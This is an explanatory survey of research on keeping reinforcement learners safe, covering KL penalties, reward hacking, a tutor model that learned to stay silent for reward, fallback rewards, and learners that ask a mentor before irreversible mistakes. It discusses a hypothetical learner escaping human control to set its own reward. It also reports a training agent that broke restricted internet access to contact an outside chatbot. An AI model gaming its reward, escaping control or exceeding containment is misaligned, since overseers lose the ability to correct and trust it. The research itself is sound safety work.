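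Penalizing a model for moving away from its original policy may not stop *reward hacking*, in which the learner raises its proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to write answers that another language model, acting as judge, would score highly. A stronger judge supplied the reference scores. Reward hacking was similar with no penalty and with each of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty in 2023. The new test used only one learner and one training judge, so it doesn't rule out a benefit in other setups.

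A stronger penalty can stop the learner from improving. *ARMOR* (2026) took a learner at its best point, just before more training made it worse, and continued training with that version as the new base policy, using different penalty strengths. None of the usual KL penalties kept training stable while still allowing improvement, and a penalty strong enough to keep the learner close to the base policy also stopped it from learning.

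Replacing the base policy at intervals can work better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares these *reference resets* with a penalty that weakens over time. In theory, both approaches have the same best policy after i rounds, because i resets with strength β allow as much change as one penalty with strength β/i. In the experiments, the weakening penalty beat a fixed one, and resets beat both. The researchers attribute this to resets keeping the learner near answers the reward model has already scored reliably. However, each reset also lets the learner move further from the original imitation of people, so the penalty increasingly relies on the reward model having been right in earlier rounds.

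### A clone that is too sure of itself

The base policy can also cause problems by itself. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports one in simulated robots. The base policies were clones that predicted a bell curve of possible actions for each state, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². A small variance means a confident prediction.

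These clones became more confident in states unlike those in their demonstrations, when they should have become less confident. Training rewarded them for fitting the recorded actions but did not constrain their variance elsewhere. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the clone's variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them.

This makes the KL penalty pull hardest where the clone knows least. If the learner takes action a, the penalty pulls it towards the clone's mean with a force proportional to:

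(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

If the learner's action is 0.5 away from the clone's mean, the pull toward that mean is 50 when the variance is 0.01 and 500 when it is 0.001. The reward for a better action may be far too small to outweigh this pull, even if the clone's mean is a poor guess.

Rudner and colleagues confirmed this with a clone whose average actions earned 60% of the best possible return. They kept those averages fixed and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the training updates grew enormously, and the learner's return became unstable or stayed low. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

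Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem, because it limits the size of the pull but doesn't make the clone less certain as the robot moves away from the demonstrations. Averaging several neural networks didn't fully solve it either.

The proposed fix replaces the neural network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that compares each new state with the recorded ones. Its variance grows as the new state becomes less like them, so the penalty is strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere. To test whether the variance was responsible, Rudner and colleagues gave several base policies the same average actions in the door task and changed only their variances. The learner succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process's variance, but with variances from neural networks its success rate reached at most 20% and then fell.

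The complete method opened the door in 90% of attempts after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the steps that the previous best method, AWAC, needed. On the half-cheetah, it learned as well from one demonstration as from 15. With 15,000 recorded steps, each training round took 47 seconds instead of 12.

Rudner and colleagues measured returns but did not measure accidents. A base policy that represents its uncertainty lets the learner explore where there are no demonstrations, which is useful in a simulator. This freedom is a weakness when the base policy is used as a guard, because the learner may do something there that the demonstrator would never have done.

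### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Cohen and colleagues examine this second danger. They consider a base policy that imitates a person trusted at least to avoid particular bad outcomes, and ask whether a learner that stays close to the imitation also stays close to the person.

A biased coin shows why it may not. Suppose heads is a harmful action, and the trusted person τ never chooses it. The base policy β has learned from a limited number of examples, so it gives heads a probability of 1%. The learner π copies the base policy exactly. (In this example β is a policy, not the strength of the penalty.) The divergences are:

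| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| From the person to the base policy, KL(τ ‖ β) | 0.01 |
| From the learner to the base policy, KL(π ‖ β) | 0 |
| From the learner to the person, KL(π ‖ τ) | infinite |

The third value is infinite because the learner sometimes does something that the person never does. Training an imitator makes only the first value small, and the KL penalty controls the second. Safety depends on the third, which can be infinite no matter how small the other two are.

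This gets worse when the learner also earns reward for heads. The base policy already gives the harmful action some probability, which training can increase.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would make such errors in new situations. Their imitator, ξ, is *Bayesian*. It considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour and the world's responses, and gives more weight to programs that are short and have predicted well so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is impossible to run in practice but is a standard mathematical model of careful prediction.

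Suppose the imitator has been trained on years of a person's behavior, and then something happens for the first time. One program in the mixture predicts that the person will behave as usual. Another makes identical predictions until this event, then predicts a completely different policy. Both programs fit the past equally well, however much data there is. The imitator can give more weight to the first only because it is shorter, and the difference in length is small if the change is simple to describe.

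Theorem 1 makes this precise. U is the learner's utility, such as the sum of its rewards, E is the event, and h is everything that has happened so far. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. V is the expected utility according to the imitator's own predictions of the world, and V\* is the highest value any policy can reach. There is a constant d such that, whenever E happens for the first time, then for every v below V\* some policy π satisfies:

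V(π) > v and KL(π ‖ ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))]/log 2

After any new event that is simple to describe, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and stays fairly close to the imitator, even if the people the imitator copies would never behave that way.

The proof constructs the policy by giving every program in the mixture a twin that starts searching for high reward once E has happened. The search takes the number v·ξ(h) as an input, which explains the last term in the bound, and d covers the remaining code. If the twin is Δ bits longer, it has at least 1/2^Δ of the original's weight. With Δ = 20, for example, the high-reward policy has at least about a millionth of the total weight, so the penalty for switching to it is at most 20 × log 2, or about 14 nats. A realistic Δ would be larger. The penalty doesn't grow with the number of steps after the switch.

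(This calculation multiplies Δ by log 2, whereas the published formula divides by it. The published bound still holds, but it is about twice as loose as necessary.)

Limiting the KL divergence would therefore stop the learner only if the limit over its whole lifetime were fairly tight. More training data helps very little. It makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues also prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

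A different measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. Total variation distance measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 would let the learner take a catastrophic action 1% of the time, even if the base policy matched the person perfectly and gave that action a probability of zero. A KL limit would forbid the action in that case. The flaw Cohen and colleagues describe is mainly in the imitator, and they propose one that asks for help when it is uncertain.

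The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can exist within the limit, but not that training would find it. The danger also depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider a capable learner that could get the most reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward to the maximum. If good behaviour were enough to earn high reward, a policy with near-maximum reward would be welcome.

### A tutor that learned to say nothing

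To test whether the argument applies to real language models, Cohen and colleagues trained a learner to write a tutor's lines in a chat with a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, without further fine-tuning, played the student and also served as the learner's base policy. After each student reply, another program scored how positive the reply's wording was, from 0 to 1, and the learner received this score as its reward. Each chat lasted 256 tokens.

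The researchers first tried the usual penalty with a fixed strength. Either the penalty was too strong for the learner to make progress, or the learner found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered. They therefore built a policy whose total divergence per chat could not exceed a fixed limit, which is stricter than normal practice. The limit was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

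With 20 nats, the learner learned that the tutor could say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply scored 0.5 for being neutral. Short exchanges also left room for more replies, which raised the total reward. The learner switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. With 10 nats, it couldn't force complete silence, but it used most of its budget to move towards silence.

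The learner incurred the penalty for this strategy mainly at the start. The first few empty lines were unlikely under the base policy, but once the chat contained several, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further penalty. This resembles the switch in the proof of Theorem 1, where the learner incurs a penalty once and then follows a new policy.

The average penalty per token can be misleading. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token, which seems like a small departure. When chats were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total.

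A budget of 10 nats lets the learner always do something that the base policy would do about once in 22,000 attempts, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the learner moved further from people than from the model that imitates them, as in the coin example.

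GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of chats. It rated the base model's tutor above the 20-nat tutor in 88.7% of pairs and above the 10-nat tutor in 84.7%. It rated the 10-nat tutor above the 20-nat tutor in 82.3%, so the larger budget produced worse behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues say that these results do not directly validate the theory, because both the base model and the training process were too weak. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator. Silence was also a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. The experiment did show that a learner can use a small budget to redirect its base policy towards simple behaviour unlike a person's. The evidence comes from seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the learner had not gained enough reward.

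### Rewarding a safe way to give up

When a learner can't answer a question, not answering may be the best response, but ordinary training gives no credit for it. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of success has a higher expected reward than not answering. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to make a safe fallback part of the learner's own policy. The learner might say that it doesn't know, undo its changes or pass the task to another model.

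The reward is 1 for success, c for the fallback and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. A learner that maximises this reward should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above c. With c = 0.4, an attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3, which is below the fallback's 0.4, so the learner should use the fallback.

Arora and colleagues first tested this in a maze. The goal was always reachable but hard to find within 50 steps, while a safe square lay at the end of a short, clear passage. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. They trained a small neural network with RLOO, a standard algorithm similar to GRPO, and several values of c:

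| Reward for the safe square | What the learner did |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost never used the safe square |
| 0.2 | Sometimes reached the goal, but soon stopped improving |
| 0.3 or more | Always went to the safe square |

The useful range was therefore very narrow. An untrained learner rarely reaches the goal, so a generous fallback immediately looks better than trying. Once the learner always goes to the safe square, it has no successful attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as one outcome becomes certain, even if it is a poor one.

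Their method, GracefulRL, changes the objective. If p_success and p_error are the probabilities of success and error on a task, the learner maximises:

(1 − c) × log p_success + c × log(1 − p_error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, which always pushes the learner to keep trying. Suppose c is 0.4 and the learner succeeds 1% of the time, makes an error 1% of the time and otherwise uses the fallback. If success rises to 2% and use of the fallback falls from 98% to 97%, the expected reward rises by only 0.006, but the new objective rises by 0.42.

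This has a drawback for safety. If attempts at a task succeed with a fixed probability q below c, the formula is highest when the learner attempts the task in a share (1 − c)/(1 − q) of cases. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the learner would still try 22% of the time and make an error in 20% of all cases, whereas the ordinary reward would be highest if it never tried. In practice, training estimates the formula from a limited number of attempts and favours only the fallback when none succeeds. But on tasks where attempts occasionally succeed, the learner will keep taking some bad risks.

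GracefulRL avoided the collapse in the maze. Arora and colleagues then trained two small language models on mathematics problems, each with an instruction telling the model how cautious to be. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the larger model made errors on 79.1% of questions when told to always attempt an answer. With the most cautious instruction, errors fell to 8.9% while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points, because the model declined most of the questions it would have got wrong. With the standard algorithm and c = 0.4, the smaller model learned to decline every training problem.

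The caution carried over to unanswerable questions in subjects such as history and medicine. The score for this test runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of these questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. It rose from 0.47 with a mildly cautious instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.59.

The last test was Minesweeper, a puzzle in which revealing a hidden mine ends the game. Avoiding every mine without finishing the puzzle counted as the fallback. The version with c = 0 is the existing method MaxRL, which gives no incentive to fail safely rather than reveal a mine.

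| Reward for fallback | Method | Mines hit | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MaxRL | 17.0% | 67.4% |
| 0.25 | GracefulRL | 13.4% | 66.0% |
| 0.5 | GracefulRL | 6.0% | 77.4% |
| 0.5 | RLOO | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | GracefulRL | 5.6% | 73.6% |

The learner without a fallback reward hit most of its mines late in the game, when a risky move was its only chance of getting any reward. A fallback reward of 0.5 reduced these risky moves and increased the number of puzzles solved. Arora and colleagues suspect that cautious play kept the board in safer positions, which made the puzzle easier to finish.

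Unlike a recovery policy, this guard needs no separate controller or estimate of danger. But it relies on a checker that can distinguish between a success, a safe fallback and an error. A wrong answer that the checker accepts would still earn full reward. The learner also has to make errors during training to find out which tasks it can't do. These errors are harmless in mathematics and Minesweeper, but Arora and colleagues have not tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks, where an error could cause real damage.

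Training runs reached real systems in 2026. OpenAI had relied on restricted internet access to contain its agents, but on September 20 an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, according to a company account reported that month by the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Anthropic said in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

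## Asking a mentor before an irreparable mistake

A learner trained with GracefulRL learns which tasks to decline by failing at some of them, which is impossible if the first failure is final. Some theorists have therefore studied learners that ask a teacher, usually called a *mentor*, what to do before they act. They prove that such a learner can avoid irreparable mistakes almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, though the proofs hold only under conditions that few real tasks meet.

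### Why a low average risk is not enough

Theorists usually measure a learner's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy. A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If regret grows like √T, the learner might lose 100 points in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 points in a million, so its average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 points per round. This falling average is a good result if each lost point is a missed sale, but not if it is a fatal crash.

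Small risks also add up. A car with a 0.01% chance of a fatal crash in each round survives 10,000 rounds with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. For a 99% chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds, the risk per round has to be about one in a million.

Standard theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every error. Some assume that the learner is reset at the start of each attempt, and others that it can always return to any earlier state. A third group uses a standard that measures only how well the learner acts from the state it has reached. A learner that has driven a car off a cliff then counts as successful, because no action at the bottom is better than any other.

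In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a *trap* if it permanently reduces the reward a learner can earn. Algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter, and smarter exploration doesn't solve the problem. Suppose pressing one button earns a point per round forever, pressing another earns nothing forever, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Any rule that picks the right button would fail if the buttons were swapped, so the learner needs information from someone who already knows which one is right.

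### Scoring the chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, propose a model in which survival is the only goal. In each round the learner sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, whose action then takes effect. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the difference between two such products:

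R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, learner's action)

If the mentor's payoffs over three rounds are 0.99 each, the mentor survives with probability 0.97. A learner with payoffs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9 survives with probability 0.88, so its regret is about 0.09. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the learner asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds. Regret covers the whole learning period, so a crash in training counts in full. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

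When the learner asks, the mentor only has to do what they would normally do, whereas the overseer in the Atari experiments had to recognise a bad proposal. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a person may not recognise that a complicated plan leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves.

The learner also needs some way to reuse an answer. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′:

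|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Suppose the mentor brakes when the car ahead is 20 metres away, and L is 0.002 per metre. Reusing that answer at 20.5 metres instead of asking again lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.001.

### When a few questions cannot be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, a learner that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case expected regret approaching 1. On some problems, the learner will almost certainly make an irreparable mistake that the mentor would always avoid.

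To construct one, they describe each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. The other action carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. This keeps the risk from changing abruptly, so local generalization holds.

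If a learner asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, with 10,000 sections and L = 1, it never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections. It therefore has to guess in about 90% of rounds, and about half of those guesses are wrong. Each of these 450,000 errors lowers the chance of survival by only 0.000025 on average, but together they reduce it to about one in 77,000.

With a million sections, each error would carry so little risk that the learner would have about a 78% chance of surviving even if it were wrong every time. The problem is hardest when there are far more sections than questions but far fewer sections than rounds.

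### When questions are enough

The positive result rules out a mentor whose answers are this unpredictable. Besides local generalization, it needs the following:

- The mentor follows one fixed rule and answers every question.
- The learner knows a class of rules that includes the mentor's.
- Either this class has finite *VC dimension* and the situations arrive with some randomness, or it has finite *Littlestone dimension*.
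- The learner can measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class has a rule for every combination of answers. If every rule has the form "brake when the gap is below some length", the VC dimension is 1. For any single gap, some rule brakes and another does not, but no rule brakes at 30 metres and keeps going at 20. The randomness condition prevents an opponent from choosing the situations that would confuse the learner most. Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows for such an opponent, is infinite even for these braking rules. Plaut and colleagues prove the result first for two possible actions and then extend it to more.

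The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The learner starts with a finite list of rules that approximates the whole class, and gives each rule the same weight.
2. In a small, random share of rounds it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every rule that would have answered differently.
3. In other rounds it picks a rule at random, in proportion to the weights, and considers the action that rule proposes.
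4. It looks up the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

If the proposed action is to keep going, an earlier case in which the mentor braked does not count, however similar it was.

Hedge limits the number of errors, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each one. If n numbers describe the situation, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes roughly T^(1/(2n+1)) errors over T rounds, and each adds roughly T^(−2/(2n+1)) to the regret. With n = 1 and a million rounds, that means 100 errors that each add 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. With a billion rounds, there are ten times as many errors but each adds a hundredth as much, so the total falls to 0.001. The learner keeps making mistakes, but they do little harm because they happen only in situations very close to ones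 it has asked about.

### Adding states and rewards

This model compares the learner with the mentor in the same situations. If the learner steers onto a cliff edge, it is compared with a mentor on that edge, so steering there counts against the learner only if that step was itself scored as risky. The model also has no goal besides survival, so a learner that kept its car parked would do very well. The 2024 paper ends with the question of whether a learner could both survive and earn reward when its actions change what happens next.

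Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can, under similar assumptions. The learner and mentor now start from the same state and follow separate paths, and regret is the difference in their total rewards. If the learner falls into a trap on its first step, it loses everything the mentor goes on to earn. Local generalization now also requires that when the learner uses the mentor's answer from a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states are nearly the same as under the right answer.

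The proof splits the lost reward into the part lost by reaching worse states than the mentor and the part lost by acting worse in the states the learner reaches. The learner never sees its payoffs, so the earlier safety bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving from one state to another. With these payoffs, the bound implies that the learner's path stays close to the mentor's.

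If the safety bound is R, the learner loses at most (T + 1) × R in total reward. With R = 0.03 and a million steps worth up to one point each, it loses at most about 30,000 points. The average loss per step still approaches zero as T grows.

The learner doesn't observe the reward either, so a misspecified reward cannot mislead it. But it also cannot discover that some action is better than the mentor's.

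The number of questions depends heavily on n, because the learner has to ask about every region of an n-dimensional space. The table gives the bounds for a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing the situation | Safety regret, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Safety regret, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 373,000 | 0.18 | 178,000 |
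| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

The newer algorithm asks the mentor fewer questions but is slightly less safe. If ten numbers described each scene, both algorithms would ask in more than half of all rounds and still guarantee very little. The 2024 bound would guarantee a regret of 0.01 only after about 10⁴² rounds. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a practical version would need a much shorter description of the scene. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting from recorded data, so that the learner's questions would not have to cover the whole space.

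### A learner that can outdo its advisor

In three older proposals, the learner uses Bayesian reasoning to decide when to ask its mentor, weighting hypotheses about the world, the mentor or both. In two of them, the learner also uses the reward, which allows it to do better than its mentor.

Kosoy's learner works with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor (her word for the mentor). The states and actions are also finite in number. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action in every state. An advisor who meets these conditions can still perform poorly. In a world without traps, even an advisor who acts at random meets them.

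At regular intervals, the learner draws a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows the best policy for it. It discards hypotheses whose weight becomes very small. Before each action, the learner checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the learner lets the advisor act.

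The guarantee is unusually strong because it measures regret against the best possible policy instead of the advisor's. Average regret approaches zero as the learner's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows. The number of questions grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so a learner with a horizon 10,000 times as long asks about ten times as many questions.

However, the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses, N, at least as fast as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this factor alone is 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the horizon is longer than about 10¹² steps (ignoring a constant). The bound also requires the world and the advisor to match one of the hypotheses.

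### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter allow an infinite list of world-models, whose predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far. Their *pessimistic agent* keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and estimates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when that estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by a random margin, or when its worst-case reward is zero.

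The safety proof uses the same kind of twin as the theorem about KL penalties. For any event E that has never happened, the twin makes the same predictions as the true world-model until E occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against the twin before E happens. If the agent's set of models includes the twin, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Such twins let the KL-penalised learner behave in unfamiliar ways with little penalty, but here they keep the agent away from unfamiliar behaviour.

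The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by itself is at least:

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

w_E is the twin's weight before the agent has seen any evidence. If w_E is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. With β = 0.95, the formula guarantees nothing. Nobody has to describe E in advance, but the agent's models must be complex enough to include its twin. The agent also treats harmless new events with the same suspicion as harmful ones.

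The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice as much reward as the other. In the long run the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. In general, its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

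These results assume that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers, but not that the mentor is skilled. However, they describe the limit of an infinitely long run, and Cohen and Hutter know of no bound on how long a learner in such a general setting takes to perform well. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

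*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) leaves out reward. Its learner only imitates a demonstrator, in a world that never restarts and where one mistake can change everything that follows. The demonstrator may act partly at random, so the learner cannot reject a model of them because of one unexpected action.

The learner keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives it:

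| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ask | – | – | – | 0.2 |

The two lowest values add up to 0.8, so the learner asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. It would never ask if all the models assigned the same probabilities. If even one model gave accelerating a probability of zero, the learner would never accelerate on its own.

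If the set of models is large enough, it will very probably always include the true model. The learner then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, which protects against every kind of harm the demonstrator avoids. The sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities over all time is finite. A learner that kept asking in 1% of steps would make this sum infinite, but one that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would not. The second learner would ask roughly 2,000 questions over a million steps and would keep asking after that, though less and less often.

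This imitator could repair the KL penalty for language models, which fails when an ordinary imitator gives some probability to things people would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove in a later paper that limiting a learner's KL divergence from the asking imitator also limits its divergence from the person. The asking imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so the learner's divergence from it is at least as large as its divergence from the person.

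But the learner may have no way to act within the limit. In the example above, the imitator's probabilities for braking and accelerating add up to only 0.8, so a learner that always acts has a divergence of at least −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats, at each such step. It would use up a budget of 20 nats within about 90 such steps. The learner must therefore be free to do nothing and wait for help. Waiting is safe only in tasks where the delay does no harm.

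### When the mentor makes a mistake

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues measure the learner against the mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per round has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, and a learner that does equally badly has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues therefore want a mentor who is almost always safe in any high-stakes application, and suggest that it may be better to abandon the application if no such mentor exists.

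This is harder because the theorem requires long runs. In the simplest case in the table, the regret bound took a million rounds to fall to 0.01. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk per round has a 37% chance of surviving that long.

The methods also differ when a mentor takes a risk and no harm follows. The asking imitator may repeat the risky action, but no more often than the mentor would. Kosoy's learner treats anything the advisor might do as safe, so it may take a risky shortcut every time if the shortcut earns more reward. Her proof assumes the advisor never takes such risks, but a real learner would have no way to tell whether that is true.

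Cohen and Hutter's agent loses its protection against any event that has already happened. In Road Runner, for example, if a mentor had died even once on Level 1, the agent could then learn to die for points.

The 2024 and 2025 models also assume a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same situation, and who answers before anything else happens. Neither assumption holds for the people in the robot studies, who timed their takeovers inconsistently and often made things worse.

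### Similar situations and impossible computations

Local generalization depends on how the learner describes a situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar cancer risk. But if the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a description that recorded only the width would place the spots close together, and the learner might wrongly reuse the answer for one on the other. A better description would place them far apart.

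The learner doesn't need to know this description or the value of L, but it needs accurate distances. If a wet road and an icy one look almost the same to its camera, it may not ask the mentor before driving onto the ice. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also prove that without the assumption, when every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the problem is impossible even with a simple class of rules and some randomness in the situations.

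Computing time is another obstacle. The 2024 algorithm has to update a list of up to (41/ε)^d rules, where d is the VC dimension and ε sets how closely the list approximates the class. For a million rounds with n = 1, ε is 0.0001, so with d = 10 the list could contain about 10⁵⁶ rules. Plaut and colleagues say their 2025 algorithm, which needs a similar list, is not ready for practical use.

The Bayesian methods are no easier to run. Kosoy's learner can update its beliefs only because it has a short list of hypotheses, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple world-models. For the asking imitator, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of neural networks might stand in for the set of plausible models. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. Like the ten networks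 in TS2C, the networks in this group might all miss the same danger, and then the learner wouldn't ask the mentor.
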